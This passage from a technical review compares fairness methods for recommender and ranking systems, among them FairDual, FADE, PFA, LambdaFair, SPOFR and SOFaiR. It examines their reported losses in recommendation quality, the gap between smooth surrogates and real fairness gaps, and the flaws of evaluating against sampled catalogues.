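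More groups make such mistakes more likely, because at least one will look bad by chance. If all groups are equally well off, the worst of 7 will appear about 1.4 standard errors worse than average, and the worst of 100 about 2.5. Smaller batches increase the standard error. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 items, Xu and colleagues found that training ended further from the best solution with smaller batches and with more groups.

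Their remedy, FairDual, turns the problem into a weighted sum:

$$\sum_g s_g\,\ell_g$$

For fixed weights $s_g$, this is an ordinary sum again, and the batch losses add up to the full loss. FairDual applies the fairness requirement through these weights. After each batch, it estimates how much each group has received in the rankings and compares this with what the group is still due. Groups that have received too little get more weight in the next batch.

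FairDual keeps the weights from swinging with every batch by blending the latest comparison with earlier ones and penalising large changes in the weights. To avoid ranking the whole catalogue, it uses a random sample of items to estimate what each group receives. It scores the sample with a frozen copy of the item model, which it refreshes periodically. In a case study on news recommendations, the weight of sports articles, which had little exposure, rose during training, while the weight of general news stayed low.

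Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the Jensen gap that, with the constants collected, has the form

$$J\le\frac{c_1}{\eta}+\frac{c_2\,G^2\,\eta}{B}+\frac{c_3\,G^2}{\eta}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $G$ the number of groups and $\eta$ the penalty on changing the weights. They say that the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$ if $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$. With that choice, though, the first and last terms grow with the batch size. The stated rate follows if $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{B}$ instead, so the exponent is probably a misprint. At that rate, halving the bound takes batches four times as large.

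In the simulation, FairDual's Jensen gap was smaller than its rivals' and stayed nearly constant across batch sizes. This solves the batch problem but not the mismatch between the smooth gap and the real one. FairDual uses ordinary cross-entropy losses and estimates exposure from scores, so training can get very close to the best value of that objective and still leave a group with poor positions in the real lists.

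### Checking the real gap

One safeguard is to compute the real gap on held-out data and report it beside the surrogate gap. This takes little extra work, since evaluation needs no gradient. The test should use the list length users will see and rank the full catalogue, rather than a random sample of items like FADE's.

Held-out gaps are noisy too. With one wanted film per MovieLens user and hit rates near one half, the standard error of the gap is 0.014, so a measured gap below about 0.03 is hard to distinguish from zero. Comparing two models on the same users usually gives a more precise estimate of the change in the gap.

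Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, uses the real gap to choose the fairness weight. It trains with a signed surrogate, so the model favours one group when the weight is low and the other when it is high. SearchFair then measures the real gap, moves the weight halfway toward the side that should reduce the gap, and repeats this about ten times. Lohaus and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a strongly convex objective, the real gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight between the low and high values must bring the gap to zero.

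The same search would be possible with FADE's one-sided loss, which is also signed. A recommender's objective is generally not convex, and the real gap might jump across zero, but the search would at least target it directly. The search needs separate data for the final test. It also needs a check on prediction quality, because SearchFair and the other fair methods reached equal acceptance rates on the Adult data by giving almost everyone the same prediction.

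Yao and colleagues correct the surrogate by multiplying one group's surrogate values by a factor that makes the surrogate gap equal the real gap. They update this factor during training. For Cara and Dina, multiplying Dina's soft hit by 1.35 would remove the false gap. In their classification tests, the correction helped unbounded surrogates but sometimes made bounded ones less fair. They suggest that matching the gap in the training data too closely can hurt, because that gap is only an estimate.

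A developer can also recompute the surrogate gap of a finished model at several temperatures without retraining it. The table shows the results for the two pairs of users with the same surrogate gap at temperature 3.

| Temperature | Cara and Dina (real gap 0) | Ann and Bea (real gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

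The pairs look the same at temperatures of 3 and above but are easy to tell apart at 0.3. The surrogate gap for Cara and Dina grows as the temperature falls before disappearing, so testing only one small change in temperature could mislead. A small gap at temperature 10 doesn't indicate fairness either, because every soft hit is close to one fifth at that temperature. If the surrogate gap at the training temperature differs greatly from the gap at a temperature near zero, the fairness loss has been acting largely on differences in score leads. Retraining at a lower temperature may help if the developer also retunes the fairness weight.

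## How much overall recommendation quality is lost?

In the tests that give figures, adding a smooth fairness loss to training lowered a recommender's average quality by between 0.5% and 13.5%. The drops were smallest when training narrowed the difference between two large groups, and largest when it spread exposure among 1,645 breweries. Average quality can hold steady even when one group's recommendations get worse.

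### A smaller gap between users

Yoo and colleagues tested FADE on MovieLens and ModCloth, using matrix factorisation and a neural recommender. They trained each model on the oldest 60% or 70% of the ratings and divided newer ratings into seven periods. They then updated each model one period at a time and tested it on the remaining periods. They counted an item as wanted if the user gave it more than two stars out of five.

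Compared with the same updates without a fairness loss, FADE reduced the gap by an average of 48.9% and lowered overall quality by 2.4%. When Yoo and colleagues instead retrained the model from scratch for each period, the fairness loss reduced the gap by 47.6% and lowered quality by only 0.5%.

Retraining looks cheaper partly because it starts from a weaker model. Chaining the reported averages puts all four versions on one approximate scale, with plain retraining at 100:

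| Training | Quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, no fairness loss | 100 | 100 |
| Retraining with fairness loss | 99.5 | 52 |
| Updating, no fairness loss | 101.4 | 85 |
| Updating with fairness loss (FADE) | 98.9 | 44 |

FADE's recommendation quality is about 0.6% lower than the fair retrained model's, and its gap is about 16% smaller. An update takes 3 seconds on average, compared with nearly 14 minutes for retraining.

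These averages are consistent, but two others conflict with another reported result. Yoo and colleagues report that retraining raised quality by 9.0% and updating raised it by 4.6%, compared with a model that never sees the new data. They also report that updating beat retraining in every case, which is impossible if both averages are right. A difference of one or two percent between versions is therefore weak evidence.

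### Who loses

In every case, FADE improved recommendations for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the advantaged group, by 2.06% and 3.37% on average. If the groups start at similar levels, the overall change is roughly

$$\Delta = w_0\,\Delta_0 + w_1\,\Delta_1$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the groups' shares of users. Men make up 72% of MovieLens users, which gives −1.8%. At ModCloth, buyers of small sizes make up 76%, which gives −2.1%. Both are close to the reported loss of 2.4%. If the advantaged group had been the 28% minority, the same two changes would have raised the average by 0.5%.

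For the same reason, the MovieLens average would hardly change if men's recommendations improved by 2% and women's got 5% worse. A developer who checked only overall quality would miss the decline for women.

A rough estimate from the reported percentages is that about two thirds of FADE's improvement was levelling down, meaning that it came from worse lists for the advantaged group. The percentages are consistent with each other if that group began about 12% ahead. If the disadvantaged group's initial quality is set at 100, its quality rose to about 102, while the advantaged group's fell from 112 to about 108. The gap shrank by 5.8 points, of which 3.8 came from the advantaged group's decline. The estimate treats averages over two datasets, two models and two metrics as a single case, so the true share could be quite different for any one combination.

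How much a given reduction costs depends on how many points the disadvantaged group gains for each point the advantaged group loses. If that number is $r$, closing a gap of $g$ takes $g/(1+r)$ from the advantaged group and changes the average by

$$g\,\frac{w_1 r-w_0}{1+r}$$

For an NDCG gap of 0.05 and MovieLens's shares of men and women:

| $r$ | Change for men | Change for women | Change in the average |
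|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.014 | +0.036 | 0 |
| 0.55 (roughly FADE's) | −0.032 | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| 0 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.036 |
| −0.5 | −0.100 | −0.050 | −0.086 |

In the last two rows, the gap closes but neither group gains. An $r$ of zero can arise when the disadvantaged group has supplied too little data for the model to learn its tastes. Raising the group's scores on the training data then doesn't improve its later recommendations, but the fairness loss still falls when the model ranks items less well for the other group. A negative $r$ can arise because the groups share the item parameters, so changes that worsen one group's lists also worsen the other's. The neural recommender in Wang and Ge's test, which got much worse for both men and women, is an extreme example.

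Both groups gained in the same test with LightGCN, the graph-based recommender, so neither outcome is inevitable. Improving one user's list doesn't require worsening another's, so the advantaged group's loss comes from the model and the training method.

### More equal exposure for providers

Providers do compete, because a list has only so many places. Even so, giving an overlooked provider more exposure doesn't always hurt users.

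In the earlier example, the site shows Ann and Bea each two of the items V, W and X. Both see V and then W, so provider Q, which owns X, gets no exposure. If Ann instead sees V and then X, and Bea sees X and then V, each provider gets half the exposure. Ann's NDCG@2 stays at 1, and Bea's rises from 0 to 1 because she wanted X.

Now suppose Bea wants V as well. Putting X second in both lists gives Q 39% of the exposure without lowering either woman's NDCG. To raise that share to 50%, one of the women must see X first, which lowers her NDCG to 0.63 and the average by 18%.

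PFA, the adapter that corrects a trained recommender's scores, is designed to make exposure much more equal than it is on most platforms. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* reports these results for lists of 20. The providers are brands in the two Amazon datasets, Beauty and Movies & TV, and breweries in RateBeer. SGL is another graph-based recommender.

| Data and base model | NDCG before | NDCG after | Change | Gini before | Gini after |
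|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, matrix factorisation | 0.1000 | 0.0943 | −5.7% | 0.726 | 0.628 |
| Movies & TV, matrix factorisation | 0.1137 | 0.1066 | −6.2% | 0.773 | 0.640 |
| RateBeer, matrix factorisation | 0.4952 | 0.4284 | −13.5% | 0.942 | 0.847 |
| Beauty, LightGCN | 0.1254 | 0.1204 | −4.0% | 0.710 | 0.643 |
| Beauty, SGL | 0.1639 | 0.1507 | −8.1% | 0.697 | 0.639 |

The Gini index improved every time. But the PFA paper calls the accuracy loss "negligible", which is hard to accept for a loss of 4% to 8% and plainly wrong for one of 13.5%.

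With matrix factorisation, RateBeer also had the smallest fairness gain of the three datasets relative to the quality it lost, since its Gini index fell by only 10%. Based on the reported entropy, exposure before PFA was as concentrated as if 120 breweries shared it equally and the others got none. After PFA, the equivalent number was 220 out of 1,645. A likely reason for the large loss in quality is that drinkers' tastes are concentrated on a few breweries, so moving further toward equal shares soon means showing people beers they don't want.

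A second accuracy measure, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first wanted item), fell by 6% to 10% across the three datasets. A third, labelled HR, fell by 19% on RateBeer. HR normally means the hit rate, but it can't be the ordinary Hit@20 here, because after PFA it is 0.496 on RateBeer, below the mean reciprocal rank of 0.516, and a user without a hit adds almost nothing to the mean reciprocal rank.

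The results for different adapters resemble the example with Ann and Bea. On Beauty, the single-layer adapter, which gives each item the same bonus for everyone, achieved 69% of the standard adapter's improvement in the Gini index while losing only 7% as much NDCG. A platform satisfied with a Gini index of 0.66 would therefore lose very little recommendation quality. The pattern isn't entirely regular, because adding a third layer lowered the index to 0.621 and reduced NDCG by only another 0.0003, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

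Adding the smooth NDCG term recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy lost by training on the fairness term alone, and kept most of the fairness gain. Training on the smooth NDCG term alone raised accuracy only a little above the base model's. At similar levels of fairness, the split into groups of providers also preserved more accuracy than the plain KL loss.

One fairness measure, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean), got worse on Beauty with matrix factorisation, rising from 2.07 to 2.25. It fell with the two graph-based recommenders. The coefficient squares differences from the mean, so it is sensitive to a few very large providers, whereas the Gini index also improves when many small ones gain. For example, if five providers' shares change from 45, 45, 10, 0 and 0 to 64, 9, 9, 9 and 9, the Gini index falls from 0.54 to 0.44 but the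 coefficient of variation rises from 1.04 to 1.10. On Beauty, small brands probably gained exposure in a similar way while one or more of the largest increased their lead.

### Smaller reported losses

Zhang and colleagues, who train on exposure in the first K places, report much smaller losses in recommendation quality. The table compares their model without a fairness loss to their model with a fairness weight of 100,000. The gap is the average difference in exposure between two groups of films.

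| K | NDCG@K before | NDCG@K after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.0139 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.585 | 0.0069 | 0.0042 |
| 200 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 |

NDCG fell by 0.9% to 1.2% and the gap by 32% to 65%. The standard deviations of the NDCG values are between 0.04 and 0.055, several times the losses. Zhang and colleagues don't explain whether these were measured across runs or across users. If across runs, the true loss could be zero or several times larger than reported. The gap is also calculated from each item's softmax share, so it can shrink without any change in the order of the list.

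At K = 200, a version of their loss that ignores the cut-off did better, reaching the same gap of 0.0012 with an NDCG of 0.595. At K = 50, it lost less NDCG but left a larger gap, so focusing on the top of the list helped only when the list was short.

Wu and colleagues found that adding the group term in JME-fairness, with a weight of 1, lowered NDCG@50 only slightly on two MovieLens datasets, and the drop was not statistically significant. They used a strict significance threshold of 1%, so a modest real drop could have gone undetected. Their unusual baseline already trains on exposure instead of an ordinary recommendation loss, so the result measures the drop in quality from adding the group term, not from switching to exposure-based training.

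The most encouraging result comes from a live recommender at Google. Prost and colleagues found that MinDiff reduced the gap in pairwise accuracy to 14% of its original size and had a neutral effect on overall performance in online experiments. A live test with real users is stronger evidence than a replay of old ratings, but the researchers give no figures for overall performance and don't state how small a change the experiments could have detected.

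Their test on the Adult census data does give figures, averaged over 20 runs. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the gap is the difference in false positive rate between men and women. Without a fairness loss, accuracy was 84.5%. At high weights, the older correlation penalty reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.02 but lowered accuracy to 65%. About three quarters of the people in the data earn less than $50,000, so a model that always predicted the lower income would have been more accurate and had no gap. MinDiff brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%, a loss of about 1 point compared with about 20 for the correlation penalty.

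### Testing against a sample of the catalogue

FADE's quality figures are also weak because they come from tests against only 100 random items per user. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) shows that such tests can put the wrong recommender first, even on average over many samples. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* (Krichene and Rendle) reaches the same conclusion and proposes corrections.

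For example, two recommenders might rank FADE's catalogue of 3,628 films. Recommender A puts the wanted film first for half the users and 2,000th for the rest, while Recommender B puts it 60th for everyone. With lists of 20, only A ever shows users the wanted film, so NDCG@20 on the full catalogue is 0.50 for A and 0 for B. When the wanted film is ranked against only 100 random films, A still scores 0.50, but B scores 0.62. On average, fewer than two of the random films outrank the one in 60th place, so it nearly always lands near the top of the sampled list.

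*Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) calls the practice common and severe. It considers the chance that an item in place $R$ of a catalogue of $N$ gets into the first $C$ places when the test uses $S$ random items. That happens if the sample contains fewer than $C$ of the $R-1$ items ranked above it:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{C-1}\binom{R-1}{i}\binom{N-R}{S-i}\Big/\binom{N-1}{S}$$

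With FADE's numbers, a film ranked 363rd gets into the top 20 more than 99% of the time, and one ranked 700th gets in slightly more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues' test has a similar problem. They ranked 5 films that the user had rated among 300 that the user had not. A film ranked 4,000th in a catalogue of 27,000 would have about 44 of those 300 above it, so it would usually count as part of the top 50. Their exposure gap therefore includes films ranked too low for users to see.

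Sampling can make the drop in quality from fairness training look smaller or larger than it is. If a fairness loss pushes a wanted film from first place to twentieth, the real NDCG@20 falls by 77% but FADE's sampled version falls by only 16%. If the film drops from 60th to 200th, the sampled version falls from 0.62 to 0.36, although a user who sees only 20 films would notice no change. FADE's 2.4% could therefore be an underestimate or an overestimate, and so could the changes for each group.

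Later work mostly confirms the problem. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling changed the order of algorithms more than how the data was split. Larger samples gave results closer to those from ranking all items, and the paper advises against sampling on small datasets. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) tested models that predict a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones, and found that neither random sampling nor sampling by popularity consistently gave the same order as the full catalogue. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) extends the argument to models of networks that change over time, and recommends ranking every candidate.

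*Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) makes the best case for sampling. It uses the sampled positions to estimate the full metric and argues that a good estimator can make sampling reliable. But it also describes a blind spot when K is small. Against 100 random films from FADE's catalogue, the film ranked 20th overall comes first 59% of the time, and the film ranked first always does. A single first place can't distinguish the two, so the estimator has to infer the top of the ranking from the pattern across many users. Yoo and colleagues don't apply this kind of correction.

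They also had little need to sample, because scoring every MovieLens film for every user takes only about 22 million scores. The 2023 critique considers a full test manageable even on Rees46, a shopping dataset that requires about 153 billion.

### Few runs and a chosen weight

Yoo and colleagues appear to have used a single random seed, and they report no spread between runs. The PFA results are averages of three runs, also reported without the spread. A 13.5% loss is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed, but a 0.5% loss might be.

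The choice of fairness weight can make the quality loss look smaller than it is. Yoo and colleagues chose $\lambda$ between 0 and 4 for each case and describe no separate validation data for that choice. If five weights each lose 3% of quality, and each measurement has a random error of 1 percentage point, a developer who reports the smallest measured loss will report about 1.8% on average. PFA's developers reduced this risk by choosing the weight and the stopping point on validation data. But they picked the stopping point with the best balance of accuracy and fairness without defining that balance, so another team following the same procedure could report a different loss.

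The range of cases tested is also narrow. FADE, JME-fairness and the top-K method all rely heavily on MovieLens, and films have unusually many ratings per item. FADE and the top-K method compare only two groups at a time. With more groups, a change that helps one may hurt several others, and the average becomes even less informative. On the provider side, the results for PFA and the top-K method don't show how the loss is divided among users. A 6% average loss could mean slightly worse lists for everyone, or much worse lists for people with mainstream tastes and better ones for the rest.

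## Do other ways of making rankings fair work better?

In direct comparisons, smooth surrogates narrowed gaps between users more than an adversarial method or re-ranking did. They also spread exposure among providers slightly more evenly than re-ranking or reweighting, without losing more accuracy. But the developers of the surrogate methods ran those tests, and some of the differences were tiny. Re-ranking did better on another measure of exposure and in a separate benchmark.

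### Random lists and the real metric

A recommender can avoid smoothing the sort by showing random lists. If it draws each list $R$ from the Plackett–Luce model, the list has an exact Hit@K or NDCG@K, and the probability of drawing it changes smoothly with the scores. The average metric $J$ therefore has a usable slope:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[M(R)\,\nabla\ln p(R)\big]$$

Policy-gradient training estimates this slope by sampling lists, computing the real metric $M$ for each, and making the lists with high values more likely.

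The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. Bea's item X comes first in 21% of draws, and her average Hit@1 rises by 0.17 per point of X's score. A single draw estimates this slope as 0.79 if X comes first and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.32, about twice the slope. Averaging 100 draws reduces it to 0.03. But if all 3,706 MovieLens films were equally likely to come first, there would be a 97% chance that none of the 100 draws put the wanted film first, which would make the estimated gradient zero.

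*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, by Singh and Joachims, adds to this objective a penalty for unfair exposure. Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando describe two later methods in *LambdaFair for Fair and Effective Ranking*. PL-Rank-3, by Oosterhuis, gives gradient estimates that are correct on average and takes about as much computation as sorting. Group-Fair-PL averages only over lists in which each group has its required share of the top places. The 2026 work on exposure by Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues also uses policy gradients.

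The average metric is exact only if the site shows random lists. Ann's average Hit@1 is 0.41 and Bea's is 0.21, a gap of 0.20. If the site sorts by score instead, the gap is 1. A developer who trains on random lists but shows sorted ones therefore has much the same mismatch as one who trains with a smooth surrogate.

### Weighting pairs by the change in the metric

LambdaFair works with sorted lists. It extends LambdaMART, which applies LambdaRank's weighting of pairs to boosted trees. If $i$ should rank above $j$, and swapping them would change the real metric by $\Delta M_{ij}$, the upward push on $i$ is

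$$\frac{|\Delta M_{ij}|}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}$$

and $j$ gets an equal push down. LambdaFair adds the pushes for NDCG, with weight $\alpha$, to pushes for a fairness metric, with weight $1-\alpha$.

The fairness metric, rND, compares a protected group's share of the first $b$ places, the first $2b$ places and so on with its share of the whole list:

$$\mathrm{rND}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{max}}\sum_{r=b,2b,\dots}\frac{1}{\log_2 r}\left|\frac{\text{protected items in first }r}{r}-\frac{\text{protected items}}{n}\right|$$

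The best rND is 0 and the worst is 1. Unlike relevance labels, fairness alone does not determine which of two items should rank higher. Marcuzzi and colleagues give an example with six documents, where the last two are protected and $b=3$, so the list's rND is 1. Moving one protected document into the first three places reduces it to 0, but moving both there raises it back to 1 because the group is then overrepresented at the top.

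LambdaFair therefore updates its choice of pairs as training proceeds. One version tests swaps in the current list. The other two build a target list, and when fairness and relevance conflict, one puts fairness first (rND+) and the other relevance (NDCG+). The table shows results for lists cut off at 15 items, with both metrics multiplied by 100.

| Method | Web search, NDCG | Web search, rND | Credit by age, NDCG | Credit by age, rND | Training time, web search |
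|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART, no fairness | 55.0 | 26.5 | 100.0 | 29.2 | 12 min |
| LambdaFair, swaps | 54.4 | 23.3 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 18 min |
| LambdaFair, rND+ | 54.4 | 24.6 | 99.4 | 20.4 | 18 min |
| PL-Rank-3 | 47.5 | 24.3 | 89.2 | 21.0 | 228 min |
| Group-Fair-PL | 48.8 | 24.1 | 90.8 | 20.5 | 1,272 min |

LambdaFair is about as fair as the policy-gradient methods and much more accurate. Most of its lead in accuracy probably comes from the trees, since plain LambdaMART, which has no fairness term, already leads by 6 to 11 points. The perfect NDCG on the credit data is suspicious. Marcuzzi and colleagues drew 100,000 queries of 50 people each from a dataset of only 1,000 people, so the same people probably appear in both the training and test data. On mortgage data, which they split by year, rND was between 18.9 and 19.2 for every method, including plain LambdaMART.

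With $b=5$, the value used in these tests, the metric also counts a protected item in fifth place the same as one in first, although the fifth-place item gets only 39% as much exposure under the NDCG discount.

None of the tests involved a recommender or a smooth surrogate. If the method were applied to a gap between user groups, it would reduce to reweighting. A swap in one woman's list changes the gap by the change in her NDCG divided by the number of women, so her pairs get more weight and men's pairs get less. Suppose training maximises average NDCG minus $\lambda$ times the gap. In MovieLens, where 28% of users are women, setting $\lambda=0.5$ would make women's pairs count 2.8 times as much as before and men's pairs 0.3 times as much. If $\lambda$ were above 0.72, men's pairs would have a negative weight, and training would push the films that men want down their lists.

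### An optimiser inside the model

A fairness penalty limits unfairness only on average over queries. An image search could show too many men for one query and too many women for another, and the two errors could cancel out in the average. Kotary, Fioretto and colleagues raise this objection in *End-to-End Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* (2022) and add that a developer can't reliably predict from the penalty's weight how much unfairness will remain.

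Their system, SPOFR, sets the limit directly. A neural network predicts relevance scores $\hat y$ for the items, and an optimiser then finds the best random ranking for that query:

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \hat y^{\top}\Pi\,w\quad\text{subject to}\quad |E_g(\Pi)-\bar E(\Pi)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every group } g$$

$\Pi$ is a doubly stochastic matrix of the probabilities that each item takes each position, $w$ contains the NDCG discounts, $E_g$ is the average exposure of group $g$, and $\bar E$ is the average exposure over all items. Suppose two providers have one item each, V and X, and V has the higher score. If exposure follows the NDCG discount, V comes first half the time when $\delta=0$ and up to 77% of the time when $\delta=0.1$.

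Training with the optimiser still requires a surrogate, because the optimiser's solution stays constant as the scores change and then jumps, like a sorted list. SPOFR is trained to minimise regret, the quality lost because the predicted scores $\hat y$ differ from the true relevance $y$. Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024) explain in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* that the usual way to get a gradient is to replace regret with an upper bound. The gradient comes from the difference between two solutions of the optimisation, one for the scores $2\hat y-y$ and one for $y$.

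Suppose only X is relevant, V scores 1.0, X scores 0.8 and there is no fairness limit. The adjusted scores are 2.0 for V and 0.6 for X, which put V first even though X is the relevant item. The gradient step therefore lowers V's score and raises X's, and training continues until X leads by 0.5. SPOFR thus approximates accuracy during training but enforces its fairness limit exactly for each query, averaged over that query's random lists.

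This takes a lot of computation. The matrix has 10,000 entries for 100 items and 13.7 million for the MovieLens catalogue, and SPOFR solves a problem of this size for every query at every training step. It must then break the matrix into actual lists. With more than two groups, the limits may be impossible to satisfy together.

Requiring fairness within every list can also be needlessly strict for a recommender. Suppose a site shows V and X to both Ann, who wants V, and Bea, who wants X. If each woman sees her preferred item first, the two providers get equal exposure overall and both women have an NDCG of 1. Requiring equal exposure within each woman's lists would put the wrong item on top half the time and lower each woman's average NDCG to 0.82. The stricter rule makes more sense when searching for job candidates, where an employer may see only one list.

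### Giving the worst-off more weight

Dinh and colleagues' own system, SOFaiR, drops the hard limits and uses a generalized Gini function, a weighted average in which the worst-off count most:

$$G_w(x)=\sum_i w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $x_{(1)}$ is the smallest value. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Ann's NDCG of 1 and Bea's of 0.5 give a value of 0.67. An improvement for Bea counts twice as much as the same improvement for Ann. Moving V down to third place in Ann's list would close the gap but lower the function's value to 0.50. The value never increases when a change harms one person and helps nobody, whereas a penalty on the gap can favor such a change.

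This function also involves a sort, but it sorts people or groups by how well off they are. When Bea overtakes Ann, their weights switch, which causes a kink in the function but no jump. Do and Usunier (2022) smooth the kink, and SOFaiR adapts their method. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the smoothing changes the function by at most half the smoothing parameter. This bound doesn't depend on the number of items, whereas errors in soft positions grow with the size of the catalogue.

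The ordering of the items needs no smoothing. The algorithm starts with the list sorted by score. It then adds points to items from underexposed groups, sorts again, and blends the new list into the policy with a weight of 2/3. It repeats this with weights of 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Each step takes about as long as a sort. The result is a set of lists, each with a probability, that the system can sample from.

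Do and Usunier apply this to fixed scores. SOFaiR uses it in the training loop, maximising $(1-\lambda)$ times relevance plus $\lambda$ times the generalized Gini function of the groups' average exposures. It computes the training gradient as SPOFR does. On web-search data with 20 to 100 documents per query, Dinh and colleagues found SOFaiR more than ten times faster than SPOFR on long lists and about as fair, with similar or better relevance. Singh and Joachims's policy gradient had competitive relevance but violated fairness much more. SOFaiR also worked with three to seven groups, although fairness then reduced relevance more. SPOFR found no solution at most settings.

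However, SOFaiR's objective can favour the smaller group too much when groups differ in size. Suppose one group has one item and the other has three. Equal average exposure gives both groups 0.64, so the objective is also 0.64. Always showing the single item first gives it an exposure of 1 and the others an average of 0.52. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off group and 1/3 on the other, the objective rises to 0.68. In this example, equal exposure is best only if the worse-off group's weight is at least three times the other's. Dinh and colleagues split their documents at the median or into equal quantiles, so their tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

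### Competing for exposure

For exposure among providers, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* compares its method, PFA, with eight others. CPFair re-ranks lists by treating item selection as a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the most valuable items. TaxRank re-ranks them with a method modelled on taxation. SDRO reweights the training data to help groups that the model serves badly. In the table comparing them, the base model is matrix factorisation.

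| Method | Beauty, NDCG | Beauty, Gini | Beauty, CV | RateBeer, NDCG | RateBeer, Gini | RateBeer, CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFA (smooth surrogate) | 0.0943 | 0.6282 | 2.25 | 0.4284 | 0.8467 | 4.76 |
| Multi-FR (smooth surrogate) | 0.0912 | 0.6641 | 2.19 | 0.3822 | 0.8737 | 4.79 |
| SDRO (reweighting) | 0.0935 | 0.6305 | 2.17 | 0.4152 | 0.8625 | 4.76 |
| CPFair (re-ranking) | 0.0932 | 0.6426 | 1.56 | 0.3909 | 0.8732 | 3.00 |
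| TaxRank (re-ranking) | 0.0855 | 0.6542 | 1.79 | 0.4087 | 0.8639 | 4.23 |

PFA had the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini index of the fairness methods on all three datasets, and also with the two graph-based recommenders on Beauty. Its lead over SDRO on Beauty is less than 1% in both measures and, with only three runs, could be due to chance. The lead on RateBeer is clearer.

The coefficient of variation (CV) favours re-ranking. On RateBeer, CPFair also had the highest entropy, equivalent to about 274 breweries with equal exposure, against 220 for PFA, though its NDCG was 9% lower. The PFA team used the Gini index as the main measure for choosing which version of each model to report, which may have helped PFA on that measure. (ElasticRank, another re-ranker, has a reported coefficient of 1.07 on RateBeer, but its reported entropy implies a value of at least 5.5, so one of the two numbers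 must be wrong.)

The group comparison on Beauty helps explain these results. CPFair moved the most exposure away from the largest brands, but it distributed exposure less evenly among the middle and small brands. PFA distributed it most evenly within those groups, which is a real advantage, but PFA trains on the same three groups that the test uses.

These tests don't show that smoothing explains PFA's better results. Multi-FR also uses a smooth surrogate, and CPFair beat it on every measure in the table. Multi-FR is designed to give exposure in line with past interactions, so a test of equal exposure puts it at a disadvantage. PFA's target, its small adapter and its separate treatment of provider groups may matter as much as its soft sort.

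One benchmark seems to favour re-ranking by a wide margin. In *Fair Diverse*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit of 28 fairness and diversity methods for search and recommendation. They tested some of these methods on data from Steam, a computer game shop, and measured exposure by game category. With lists of ten, the Gini index (lower means more equal exposure) was between 0.67 and 0.75 for methods that change training or prompts, and between 0.14 and 0.53 for re-ranking.

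But the conventional training methods used BPR as their base model, while the re-ranking methods used DMF, a neural form of matrix factorisation. The published tables don't include either model without a fairness method, so the improvement from each method is unknown. CPFair reached a Gini index of 0.44 while keeping 99.8% of the original lists' quality, measured by DMF's own scores. Either many games had nearly equal scores, or DMF's lists were already much more even than BPR's.

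The accuracy figures are not comparable either. For the training methods, NDCG measures how well the lists match what users chose, but for re-ranking it measures how much of the original ranking's quality remains. A list that re-ranking leaves unchanged therefore scores 1 even if the user wanted nothing on it. Xu and colleagues ran everything at default settings and say they didn't intend to compare the models.

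The benchmark's most aggressive re-ranker adds points to items from categories that are close to being the worst off. It reduced the Gini index to 0.14 and kept 93% of the original quality, as measured by the model's scores. None of the training methods in the benchmark uses soft positions, so the benchmark doesn't directly test smooth surrogates.

### Gaps between users

Yoo and colleagues compared FADE with an adversarial method, which hides users' gender or clothing size much as *Post-Training Fairness Control* does. FADE's gaps were 36.5% smaller on average, its recommendations were 1.5% better, and it was ten times faster. Yoo's team gave both methods the same incremental updates and tuned the strength of each, though over different ranges. The result is plausible, since hiding users' gender doesn't ensure that recommendations are equally good across genders.

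Yoo and colleagues also tested the re-ranker from *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*. In many cases it gave nearly the same results as no fairness method, and it took 287 seconds per update on average, against 3 for FADE. But they had to change the re-ranker because, according to them, the original measures the gap using the items that users chose in the test data, which a live system can't know in advance. Their version rescales the predicted scores to run from 0 to 1 and treats every item scoring above 0.7 as wanted.

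The example of Ann and Bea shows why this can fail. When each woman's scores are rescaled this way, V and W score above 0.7 for both women, but X, the item Bea really wants, scores only 0.67. Both women's lists would already count as perfect, so the re-ranker would change nothing.

This problem is hard to avoid because, when a system has only the scores, sorting by score already gives each user the list with the best expected quality. Rearranging the lists can close a gap by making the advantaged group's lists worse, but it adds no information about what Bea wants. A re-ranker needs extra information about users to improve the disadvantaged group's lists.

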